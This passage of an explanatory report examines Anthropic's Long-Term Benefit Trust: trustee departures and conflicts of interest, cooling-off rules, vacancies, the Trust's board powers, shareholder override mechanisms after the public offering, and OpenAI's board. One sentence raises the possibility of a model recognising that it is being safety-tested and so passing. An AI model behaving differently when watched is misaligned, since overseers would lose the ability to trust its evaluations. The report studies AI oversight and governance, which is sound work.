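Anthropic didn't announce which seat each newcomer took, so the last column assumes that each filled the oldest vacancy. This fits Kahn's description of the seat still empty in late October as the one Cuéllar had left. Anthropic's *Announcements* page showed no further appointment up to 10 November.

### Jason Matheny and RAND's policy work

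Matheny left within months of the Trust's public launch. Anthropic said on its website that he had stepped down "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. RAND does much of its research under contract to the US government.

Suppose officials ask RAND how large an AI model should be before the law requires safety tests. A low threshold would cover dozens of small developers that can barely afford the tests, while a high one would cover only a few big companies, including Anthropic. The officials want impartial advice, but if RAND's chief executive is also an Anthropic trustee, a rival could claim that he chose the threshold to suit Anthropic. RAND would find that hard to disprove even if he had been fair.

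Confidential information creates a second problem. A trustee might learn that an unreleased version of Claude had failed a security test while RAND was writing advice for officials on that kind of failure. He would have to either withhold information the officials badly needed or break the company's confidence.

A junior researcher could deal with both problems by handing the project to a colleague. This is harder for the head of the institute, because he decides which projects get money and staff, and he would have to stay out of a growing part of his organisation's work. In the month he left the Trust, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and Anthropic's note doesn't mention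 the order.

Leaving before anything had gone wrong was cautious, but it is less clear why the same reasoning didn't apply to later trustees. Fontaine's think tank also works on AI policy, and Cuéllar ran Carnegie, another policy institute, for most of his time on the Trust. The difference may be that RAND advises agencies under contract, while the other two mostly publish their own research. Or RAND may have asked for the resignation, in which case the decision reflects RAND's standards more than the Trust's.

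### Paul Christiano's move to government

Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced models. He has said he resigned from the Trust before taking the post.

He could hardly have done both jobs, because a federal criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect the financial interests of an organisation they serve as a trustee or director. The institute's work was bound to affect Anthropic, and in August 2024 the two signed an agreement giving the institute access to new Claude models before their release.

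Even so, counting Christiano's departure as a resignation over a conflict would be misleading. Matheny kept his job and left the Trust because the two might conflict. Christiano left because he wanted a different job, which would have conflicted with his Trust role only if he had tried to keep both. His departure doesn't show how well or badly the Trust notices conflicts among its sitting members.

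The move did create a possible conflict of interest for the government, because Christiano had just helped to oversee a company he might now have to test. Under US ethics rules, for a year after serving an organisation as a trustee, an official should normally stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality, unless an ethics officer approves. There is no public account of how the institute applied this rule to Christiano.

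### Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic announced that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both had served since 2023. Shah credited them with helping to build the Trust and appoint two directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings.

Neither of the two trustees who left, nor the company, mentioned a conflict. Both trustees had led organisations that received large grants from Coefficient Giving, a funder with links to an early Anthropic investor. This was already true when they joined, and nobody has given it as a reason for their leaving.

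When they left, Bahl wrote that she had been impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety, and Robinson wrote that he admired their commitment. These statements are only mild evidence against a quarrel, because Anthropic published them itself and people who leave a board seldom criticise it in the company's own announcement.

Trustees serve one-year terms, so "concluded" could mean that the two no longer wanted to serve or that their colleagues preferred someone new. The first explanation seems quite likely after two and a half years in an experimental role. But if trustees ever dropped a colleague for being difficult, the announcement could use the same word.

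### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

The same announcement introduced Cuéllar, who already planned to leave Carnegie in July 2026 and return to Stanford University to run a research centre for the behavioural sciences and a scholarship programme. He took over the centre that July. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer.

Abby Smith Rumsey, who chairs the centre's board, said the change "comes as a surprise to all of us", according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Cuéllar was to leave the centre on 10 August and take leave from Stanford's law school.

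Cuéllar now runs Anthropic's policy work and government relations. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reports that he answers to Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. A few weeks earlier, he had been one of the trustees with power over most of that board's seats.

Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company. Stepping down resolves the most obvious conflict, since an employee can't credibly oversee his own employer, but it doesn't settle whether the prospect of the job affected anything he did as a trustee.

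Nobody has published when the two sides first discussed the job, which is the fact that would help most. Talks that began in late July would have had little to affect, but talks in the spring could have mattered a good deal. Anthropic announced Chris Liddell as a director in February and Vas Narasimhan in April, when the Trust had only three members, so Cuéllar held a third of its votes.

His new post at Stanford is some evidence for the later date, because few people would start running a research centre in July if they expected to leave it in August. However, this also shows that a trustee who has no plans in June to join the company may have an offer by the end of July.

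His pay and any grant of shares are not public either, and may never be. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose individual pay for its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executive officers, and a head of policy may not be among them. Anthropic declined to make him available to Dastin for an interview.

Neither Dastin nor Kahn quotes anyone who criticises the move as a conflict of interest. Dastin quotes a supporter, Oren Cass, the founder of a conservative think tank, who expected Cuéllar to be "open-minded" towards the Trump administration's positions. Cass, who calls Cuéllar a friend, was commenting on whether Cuéllar suits the new job, not on whether a trustee should have taken it.

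Still, the move has a reasonable defence. Cuéllar gave up the seat when he joined the company, and Anthropic disclosed both facts in one announcement. His new job is to deal with governments, not to decide which models are safe. His record also doesn't suggest that he always tells companies what they want to hear. Dastin reports that a 2025 study Cuéllar co-led informed California's law SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers and makes large developers report on their safety standards and on incidents. If Anthropic will have a powerful policy department, the public may be better off with a former judge in charge of it.

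The main objection to Cuéllar's move is the example it sets for later trustees, who now know that the role can lead to a senior job at one of the most valuable companies in the world. This could matter even if Cuéllar's own conduct was faultless.

His move also created a new tie between the company and the Trust. According to The Harvard Crimson, Cuéllar joined Harvard's top governing board, known as the Harvard Corporation, in 2019 and still sits on it. Stubbs, who joined the Trust in October, is a Harvard professor. An Anthropic executive now helps govern the employer of a trustee who is supposed to help hold Anthropic's leaders to account. The practical risk looks small, because Stubbs has tenure and such a governing body doesn't normally deal with a single professor's salary. But Delaware's courts took university ties seriously in the Oracle case, and Cuéllar could easily promise to stay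 out of any Harvard decision that affects Stubbs or the university's purchases of AI.

### Can a future job sway a sitting overseer?

Researchers can't test this on Anthropic's trustees, because only one has moved to the company and most of the Trust's work is private. They have studied the question in other professions where people often go to work for the businesses they used to judge.

Credit analysts are a close match. They grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later take jobs at companies they have graded. In a 2016 study of such moves, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared each analyst's ratings with those a different agency gave the same company, which helps rule out that the company had simply become safer. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered.

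Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found something similar in 2018 among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that could plausibly have hired them. The second result is more worrying for the Trust. It suggests that the hope of a job can affect people's decisions about a firm they never join, so counting the trustees who move to Anthropic would understate the problem.

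The prospect of a later job can also make officials tougher. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues published a study of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On the whole, those who later joined law firms that defend such cases had got tougher results while in government. A tough record makes a lawyer more attractive to employers, and the firms that might hire these lawyers were not the companies they were suing.

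A trustee's situation is more like the credit analyst's, because the company under review is also the possible employer. Anthropic might still value a trustee who asks hard questions, and its leaders often say they want to hear criticism. But executives make the job offers, and they would need unusual self-discipline to recruit someone who had recently tried to remove one of their allies from the board.

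All of this can happen without a corrupt bargain, because someone who admires a company is likely both to judge it favorably and to want to work there. When Cuéllar joined the Trust, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of their work on society. Such praise is standard, but it illustrates why the research is hard to interpret. Sincere admiration could explain part of what looks like an attempt to get a job.

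### Waiting periods for auditors and officials

Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's job doesn't mention a cooling-off period. He went straight from the Trust to the job, so if the Trust had a rule requiring one in August, it either didn't cover his move or allowed an exception.

Several rules in American law could serve as models. The last column shows roughly what each would have meant for Cuéllar if it had applied to trustees.

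| Who it covers | What it requires | Effect on a move like Cuéllar's |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | A year's gap between auditing a company and becoming its chief executive or a senior finance officer, or the audit firm loses the client | None, because a policy job is not on the list |
| Senior bank examiners | No pay for a year from a bank they were recently in charge of examining | A wait until August 2027 |
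| Senior federal officials | No lobbying of their former department for a year | He could take the job, but not lobby the other trustees |
| Federal officials looking for work | No part in matters that affect an employer they are negotiating with | He would have had to step aside as soon as talks began |

The rule for bank examiners is the closest comparison. Like a trustee, a senior examiner sees a company's confidential information and can make its managers' jobs harder. Congress made all senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they had examined, rather than trying to judge each one's motives. The rule covers consulting as well as ordinary employment, so a bank can't get around it by paying an examiner a retainer during that year.

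The rule for auditors is too narrow to copy, but one of the reasons for it is relevant to trustees. An auditor who joins a client knows how the audit team works, and former colleagues may hesitate to challenge a friend. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke served with Cuéllar and may now have to judge policies that he writes. A one-year ban on lobbying the trustees would help a little, but it wouldn't remove the influence of friendship.

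A waiting period reduces the temptation because many jobs will be filled before it ends. In the invented example of a 5% chance of a job with $10 million in stock, the prospect's value would fall from $500,000 to $100,000 if only one in five such jobs were still open a year later. Some temptation remains, so the rule on negotiations also matters. A trustee who starts discussing a job should tell the other trustees within days and take no further part in their decisions.

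This would not have been a great hardship for Cuéllar, who had two posts at Stanford and a professorship. It would have been harder on Anthropic, which wanted somebody to deal with Washington at once. Dastin describes a year in which the Pentagon blacklisted the company's technology and the administration temporarily banned it from selling its best models to foreigners. But Anthropic could still have hired one of the many experienced policy people who had never been trustees.

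### Empty seats

Resignation is the cleanest way to end a conflict, but it leaves a vacancy, and the Trust has been slow to fill vacancies. It had all five members until December 2023 and had not returned to five by 10 November 2026.

| Period | Trustees in office |
|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 |
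| January to July 2026 | 3 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 |
| From October 2026 | 4 |

Over the whole period, seats were empty about 30% of the time on average. Matheny's was empty for a year and a half, and Christiano's for 21 months if newcomers filled the oldest vacancies first.

By early October 2026 the Trust had elected four directors. Because of these gaps, it had only three members when each was announced: Kreps in May 2024, Hastings in May 2025, Liddell in February 2026 and Narasimhan in April 2026. If trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they do new trustees, two votes were enough to elect each director.

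Conflicts are also more serious when the Trust is small. A trustee with a conflict needs the agreement of two others for a majority of five, but only one other for a majority of three. If one of three trustees recuses themselves, the remaining two can deadlock.

Some delay is forgivable, because the trustees have other jobs and it takes time to find someone who is well qualified, owns no stake in the company and has no serious conflicts. The original search took a year. But it is odd that a body whose main task is to fill board seats has had so much trouble filling its own vacancies. In October, loops complained that the trustees had also failed to replace Kreps, who had left the board in May.

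The trustees could shorten the gaps by keeping a list of candidates they have already checked for conflicts. They could also ask a departing member to stay until a successor is ready, unless the member is leaving because of a conflict.

### Late news of departures

Outsiders have sometimes learned of departures late. Matheny left in December 2023, but a *Time* article at the end of May 2024 named him among the people selected for the Trust without mentioning that he had left. Some people who followed the company closely were surprised to learn around then, about five months after his departure, that he was no longer a trustee.

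Anthropic has since been quicker to disclose departures. It announced Cuéllar's departure together with his new job. It also disclosed that Bahl and Robinson had left, but well down an announcement whose headline mentioned only Cuéllar's arrival.

A company listed on a US stock exchange must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must also describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. The rule covers directors and certain senior officers, but not trustees. Yet a trustee's resignation in protest could be just as important for the public to know about, since trustees are supposed to speak up for people outside the company.

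Anthropic could promise to treat trustees the same way. The promise would have almost no downside, and it would make an innocent phrase such as "concluded their terms" more believable, because readers would know that Anthropic would have to disclose a disagreement.

### Does the Trust still know enough about AI safety?

The first two trustees to leave were the two with the strongest backgrounds in AI risk. Christiano is a leading researcher who helped develop a widely used method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Matheny is more of a policy and security specialist. Before joining RAND, he founded a Georgetown University centre on emerging technology and ran the US intelligence agencies' advanced research office.

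Their replacements came from other fields. Critics were already worried that this would happen by the end of May 2024, when neither seat had been filled. Two years later, some accepted that foreign policy and economic disruption were well covered, but thought that the danger of people losing control of an AI system was not. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reached much the same conclusion, that the Trust is not an AI safety body.

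Anthropic has defended the broad mix of trustees by saying that AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole, not only technology. Shah argued in January 2026 that the Trust needed people who understood competition between nations. When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic cited AI's effect on the economy and his experience leading the Federal Reserve through a financial crisis.

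That last qualification matters because Bernanke is one of the few people who have dealt with a rare disaster in a complicated system that most experts had thought safe. He also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so he evidently takes the most extreme risks seriously. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question. As a physicist who has spent decades looking for errors in data, Stubbs could probably spot a weak safety test.

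The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which a good judge of character can do without being able to train an AI model. The trustees can ask for outside experts when they need them.

This is a decent defence of most of the seats, but not all. Someone has to know when to ask for an expert and which expert to believe. If Anthropic's staff told the trustees that a new model had passed its safety tests, a specialist might ask whether the model could tell it was being tested, but someone from another field might not think to ask. The board doesn't obviously fill this gap, because Hastings made his name in entertainment, Liddell in finance and government, and Narasimhan in medicine.

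It is also hard to find trustees who are both expert and independent. People who know the most about AI safety often have worked for an AI developer, own shares in one, or depend on the same few funders. Christiano, the most expert trustee Anthropic has had, was an old friend and former housemate of its chief executive. Strict rules on conflicts shrink an already small pool of candidates, and governments and policy institutes compete for those who remain, as both early departures showed.

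Suitable candidates do exist, though. Universities employ AI safety researchers who have never worked for Anthropic, and several governments now have institutes whose staff test advanced models. Some of those staff will leave public service each year. Having one such person among five trustees would answer most of the criticism while keeping the breadth that Anthropic values, and the Trust still had a vacant seat in November 2026.

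## What power do Anthropic's trustees have, and who can overrule them?

The one strong power Anthropic's trustees have is to choose and remove four of the company's seven directors. They don't vote on whether to release a model, and there is no publicly known case of them opposing management. The co-founders control most other shareholder votes and can probably take away the Trust's power if the company's employees agree.

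### What the trustees can do

The Trust's power comes from its single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who make up a majority of the board. Under Delaware law, other shareholders can't remove these directors without cause, because a separate class of stock elects them.

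Zinner notes that, under the final prospectus, filling one of the Trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the other directors, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats entirely as they wish, which is short of a majority.

The trustees' other powers mostly help them find things out. They can ask the company for information and resources, and they receive advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples from the September 2026 charter: handing a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else, and a transfer of most of the company's shares.

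Accounts differ on whether the trustees can block such actions. The *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz said the Trust could block important decisions, but loops found only a right to be notified, presumably meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. The November filing supports loops, because it gives Class T stock no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. If a merger were proposed, for example, the trustees could not vote it down themselves and would need the directors they had chosen to refuse it.

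### From choosing directors to stopping a release

Anthropic's executives decide whether to release a model. The board can overrule them or replace the chief executive, and the trustees can replace four members of the board, so the trustees can influence a release only indirectly. Popular AI points out that they don't approve individual changes to how Claude behaves either.

Anthropic's safety policy has given the Trust a role in decisions about releasing models, but not a veto. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy made the final decision on releasing a model. If they decided to release it, they first had to share that decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Trust. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust.

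Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are. According to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the company's plans to go public, the trustees can request an external review of these reports. This could help them a good deal, since most are not AI specialists and would otherwise depend on the company's staff. It would help more if the trustees chose the reviewer, because a reviewer whom Anthropic chose and paid would have much the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

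Even an alarming review would not stop a release by itself. If the trustees thought a model due out in two weeks was too dangerous, their quickest option would be to persuade the four directors they had already elected. All four would have to oppose the release, because the other three directors could approve it with one more vote.

If persuasion failed, the trustees could remove the directors who disagreed and elect new ones. Within the two weeks, the replacements would have to read the evidence, decide that the trustees were right and vote against the chief executive. They would owe their duties to the company, so the trustees could not order them how to vote. The trustees could prepare by keeping a few candidates ready, but the power to elect directors is much better suited to shaping the company over several years than to stopping a particular release.

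The prospectus's lack of an explicit rule, which Frazier pointed out to Stokel-Walker, adds to the problem. The board doesn't strictly need a rule, because it is already in charge of the company, but without one executives can decide which releases are serious enough to bring to the board, and directors may hear about a danger only after the launch. Anthropic could fix this by requiring a board vote before it releases any model above a stated level of risk.

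### The directors the Trust has elected

Three of the Trust's four choices were still on the board in early October 2026.

| Director | Background | Announced | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Left in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
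| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

The announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't mention the Trust, and loops used the remaining seats to work out who had elected him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

In the Trust's first three years, its directors held a majority on the board for less than seven weeks. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April gave them four of the seven seats. Kreps left in May, reducing them to three of six directors, and his seat was still empty on 7 October.

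The vacancy also gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, more power. loops reports that under the September charter, the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the three directors the Trust had elected wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, Amodei would have decided. With a fourth Trust director on the board, he could have lost the same vote four to three.

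Only the Trust can elect someone to that seat, so the trustees weakened their own position by leaving it empty. They may have had a good reason, such as a candidate who withdrew or needed time to leave another job. But a body whose main power is a one-seat majority should treat a vacancy on the board as urgent.

The safety and risk committee gives the directors elected by the Trust more influence over safety than their number alone would. In October, its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the Trust. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan has relevant experience, because a drug company has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to sell a product, and regulators can check its decision. But on a committee of two, a member with doubts can't outvote the other.

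### Have the trustees ever opposed management?

There is no public record of the trustees opposing Anthropic's management. Nobody has reported that they removed a director, elected one over the executives' objections or tried to delay a model.

This record fits several explanations. The trustees and executives may agree on most things, which is likely if the trustees chose to join because they admired the company. The trustees may also have changed decisions in private. Executives who know that a plan will upset the trustees might drop it before anyone objects, and outsiders would never hear about it. Or the trustees may have been too passive. Outsiders would need minutes of the trustees' meetings, or a candid account from a former trustee, to tell these explanations apart.

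In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and weakened its commitment to pause work on dangerous models. The change was a good opportunity for the trustees to show independent judgment, and under the previous policy's rules, the board should have consulted the Trust. The trustees might have supported the change, since a pause by Anthropic alone may achieve little, but they have not publicly explained their view. An explanation would have been better evidence of their independence than any description of the Trust's structure.

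The trustees now have a regular place to publish such reasons. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the Trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei promises to publish the report every year. The company publishes the whole report, and the commentary takes up about two pages after some fifteen pages of the company's own account. That is still enough space for the trustees to name a decision they disagreed with, and readers could also learn something if the trustees never do.

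### The override in the 2023 design

From the start, Anthropic designed the Trust so that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders (a required share of the vote above one half, such as two thirds) could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. According to Morley and colleagues, the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the Trust and its technology became more powerful.

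Anthropic didn't publish the size of these supermajorities, which led critics to suggest that the Trust might be powerless. They pointed in particular to Amazon and Google, which were putting billions of dollars into the company. Their concern was reasonable, because "large supermajority" could describe very different arrangements. If the threshold were two thirds and four large investors held 70% of the votes, those four could abolish the Trust by themselves. If it were 90% and the founders held 15%, nobody could abolish the Trust without the founders' support.

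Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because of the override, which Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch" in a report on their argument. Both were writing before Anthropic went public and created new kinds of voting stock.

### How the charter changed before the public offering

Some of the rules that limited the Trust's directors had little to do with the override. loops found that earlier versions of the charter required special approval for certain matters, which a confidential agreement listed. Either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders had to approve. (Preferred shares are the kind that venture capital investors usually buy.)

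Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would eventually elect three of five directors, or 60%, just short of the 61% needed to decide the listed matters. Four of seven would be 57%. In either case, the Trust's directors would have needed at least one other director's vote, even if they all agreed. Anthropic had dropped the 61% rule from its charter by September 2026, though loops thought the preferred shareholders' director probably still had some powers under a separate agreement.

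Anthropic gave the Trust its fourth seat in February 2026 and amended the charter again in September. In the new version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust, since even converting the Class T stock required the trustees' consent. loops concluded that any way to remove the Trust without the trustees' consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still confidential.

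Now that the agreement is public, critics can check the threshold, which they could not do in 2023. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed a separate founder agreement alongside it.

### What the public offering changed

The offering did not change the Trust's four seats, but it gave the founders control of the other three. Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis and preferred shareholders elected Razavi. Now a single general vote fills all three seats, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of that vote through its one share of Class F stock. Outside investors therefore no longer have a seat of their own.

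According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a majority of the founders decides how this share votes. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the holders of Class A stock, which Anthropic sold to the public. Issuing more stock doesn't reduce the 50.1%.

The founders can therefore keep control while owning very little of the company. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg notes that they would keep their say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their shares, when all seven together would own less than 0.2% of Anthropic.

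The table shows who owns what. The founders' and new public shareholders' stakes are estimates that assume about 18 billion shares in total, which is a $1.5 trillion valuation divided by the $83 offer price.

| Party | Share of the company | Power in general votes | Directors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust | None | None | Four |
| Co-founders | About 9% | 50.1%, plus their Class A votes | Three, in effect |
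| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 6% | Part of the other 49.9% | None, in effect |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None | None |
| Employees, through Class E stock | None | Certain limited matters only | None |

Amazon, Google and the Fund hold Class N stock, which carries the same financial rights as Class A but no vote on general matters. In 2023, critics feared that Amazon and Google might vote to abolish the Trust. Unless the trust agreement gives holders of non-voting shares a say, the 2026 structure largely removes that risk and shifts the concern to the founders.

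By the time the public offering closed, Anthropic and the selling shareholders had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). These shares carry votes, but the company warned in its first filing that public shareholders will usually be unable to change the result. Their votes matter mainly when the founders disagree among themselves.

Large investors may still have influence through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a long delay to a profitable model could also delay money the company was counting on. Zinner describes similar rights held by other suppliers but cautions that there is no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

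The offering also made this pressure easier to resist. Anthropic expected it to add about $117 billion to the $131 billion the company already had. Only about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. The board could probably afford to delay a model for a few months.

### Who would have to agree to remove the Trust's power?

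The founders' 50.1% is not enough to remove the Trust's power by changing the charter. Under Delaware law, a change like this has to pass three votes:

1. The board approves the amendment and recommends it to shareholders.
2. The holders of a majority of the general vote approve it.
3. Any class of stock whose special rights it would harm approves it in a separate vote.

The directors elected by the Trust can defeat the amendment in the first vote if all four of their seats are filled and they vote together. The founders can win the second vote on their own. The Trust can defeat the amendment in the third vote because it is the only holder of Class T stock.

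Two other ways around the charter also look difficult. The founders could try to add board seats and fill them, but the filing guarantees the Trust a majority of the authorised seats, so it would gain seats too. They could also try to merge Anthropic into a new company that has no Class T stock. Delaware law doesn't always give each class a separate vote on a merger, but the board has to approve any merger, and the Trust would get advance notice of a transfer of most of the shares.

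The trust agreement is the weak point because it controls what the trustees may do with their Class T share. A hostile override would probably take two steps. First, the required group of shareholders would vote to change the agreement, perhaps by ending the Trust or telling its trustees how to vote. Second, whoever then controlled the Class T share would consent to turning it into ordinary stock. With no Class T directors left to elect, the general vote would presumably fill all seven board seats, and the founders would control all of them instead of three.

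How hard this is depends on the size of the supermajority and which votes count under the agreement. The founders' Class A shares bring their total to at least 57% of the general vote, because at least a third of the company's shares are Class N and can't vote. The next table shows roughly how much of the remaining Class A vote the founders would need at three hypothetical thresholds.

| Supermajority required | If Class F votes count | If only Class A votes count |
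|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 23% | 61% |
| 75% | 42% | 71% |
| 85% | 65% | 83% |

If the Class F votes count toward the 75% threshold, the founders could reach it even if most other Class A shareholders opposed them. If only Class A votes count, reaching it would require broad support. It would be even harder to reach if unvoted shares count as votes against, because individual investors in American companies typically vote only about 30% of their shares.

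If the agreement instead counted every share by ownership, Amazon and Google, which own 28% of the company between them, could together block an override at any threshold above 72%. They might block one if they trusted the trustees more than the founders, but they could also ask for something in return for their support.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. This would be a large change from 2023, when the shareholders with that power were expected to be mostly investors.

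The known facts about Class E stock fit this reading. Anthropic issues it to employees other than the co-founders. It has no financial value and carries votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Such narrow voting rights suggest that employees were not meant to share in the ordinary running of the company, and the exclusion of the co-founders suggests that the employees' vote was meant as a check on them. A separate employee vote on changes to the Trust would explain both.

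Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, describes the plan somewhat differently. It reports that the company planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees would then decide between two sides that disagreed, such as the founders and the Trust. The result would be similar, because the founders would win if the employees backed them.

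Mowshowitz is therefore probably right about changes to the Trust itself, but "overrule" could suggest a broader power. Employees can't use Class E stock to elect or remove directors, and the founders can't remove the Trust's directors without cause. If the trustees elected a director whom the founders disliked, the founders and employees would have to change or end the Trust to reverse the choice, and that fight would be much more public.

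The employees would be a better check than most groups of investors in some ways. They know more about the technology than almost any outsider, and many joined because they were worried about AI. They would also learn of trouble early. For example, a founder who wanted to abolish the Trust to release a dangerous model would need permission from the people who had tested it.

Anthropic's employees are far from neutral. Executives hire them, set their pay and can dismiss them, and many own ordinary shares that would lose value if the Trust held back a profitable model. They may also be loyal to the founders. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's employees revolted when its board dismissed Altman in 2023.

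The group of voting employees could also change during a long dispute. Those most unhappy with the founders are the most likely to leave, and they lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Suppose 1,000 employees hold equal votes and 550 oppose a change to the Trust. If 120 opponents leave for rival companies and nobody else leaves, the opponents would hold 430 of the remaining 880 votes, or 49%, and the founders would win without persuading anyone. A secret ballot would protect employees who stay, and fixing the list of voters on the day someone proposes the change would prevent departures from changing who can vote.

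### What happens when the founders leave?

Lichtenberg reports that the founders' Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The founders' control doesn't automatically pass to their heirs or successors. Class T stock has no such expiry condition, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

He is probably right that the Trust would be stronger then. The other three seats would depend on thousands of Class A shareholders, who would find it harder to work together than seven old colleagues do. But large investors would matter more. Class N stock generally turns into Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would receive votes that Amazon never had. An investment fund that wanted to weaken the Trust could buy shares to gain votes.

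KSL reports that after the Class F stock ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders would elect only about a third of the directors in any year. This is meant to protect the mission from investors by making a quick takeover harder. But unless the trustees kept their power to remove directors mid-term, it could also slow the Trust down in replacing a careless director.

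The company has also planned for losing the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is fairly weak because those provisions rarely force directors to choose safety. A new owner could elect four directors who sincerely believed that faster releases would benefit humanity most.

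### Why allow an override at all?

Nobody had tried a structure quite like this at a company of Anthropic's size, and Morley and colleagues write that the company treats it as "a kind of modest experiment". New designs usually contain mistakes, and if no one could override the trustees' power over the board, a badly drafted clause could last as long as the company.

The trustees could also do their job badly. They choose their own successors, and no voter or government authority can dismiss them. Over twenty years they could become lazy, come under the influence of a rival or foreign government, or start to care more about another cause than about AI safety. The dispute between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever shows how long a conflict with a self-selecting board can last when the owner has no simple way to end it. Investors knew about these risks and might have given a young company less money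 if they had no protection against its trustees.

The rising threshold is a sensible answer to these worries, because an override is most useful in the early years, when mistakes are likely and the AI models are less dangerous. It becomes riskier later, when a release could do great harm and the profits from it could tempt almost anyone. But a higher threshold makes sense only if people have learned from the early years whether the Trust works, and so far the trustees and the company have published very little that would help anyone judge this.

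Who can use the override matters as much as the threshold for using it. The founders are well placed to notice if the trustees go wrong, because the founders understand the company and have pledged most of their wealth to charity. But the trustees are supposed to hold the founders to account, so an override that depends mainly on the founders is least trustworthy in disputes between the two groups, which are the disputes that matter most.

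Anthropic could keep the override and make it much harder to abuse. It could exclude the Class F votes and require separate majorities of employees and of Class A shareholders who are not founders. It could also require six months between the proposal and the vote, during which the trustees would keep all their powers and publish their side of the argument. A delay that long would rarely matter if the trustees were merely incompetent, but it would stop anyone from abolishing the Trust to rush out a model the trustees thought was dangerous.

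## What happened at OpenAI, whose board had limits on financial stakes?

OpenAI's board provides the best evidence so far of what happens when overseers with no financial stake confront an AI company's chief executive. From 2019, its rules limited how many directors could hold a financial stake in the business. In November 2023, four directors, three of whom held no equity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to reinstate him within days.

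### A limit on stakes, not a ban

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise the billions of dollars it expected to spend on computing power. OpenAI announced that "only a minority of board members" could hold financial stakes in the new arm at one time, and that members with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

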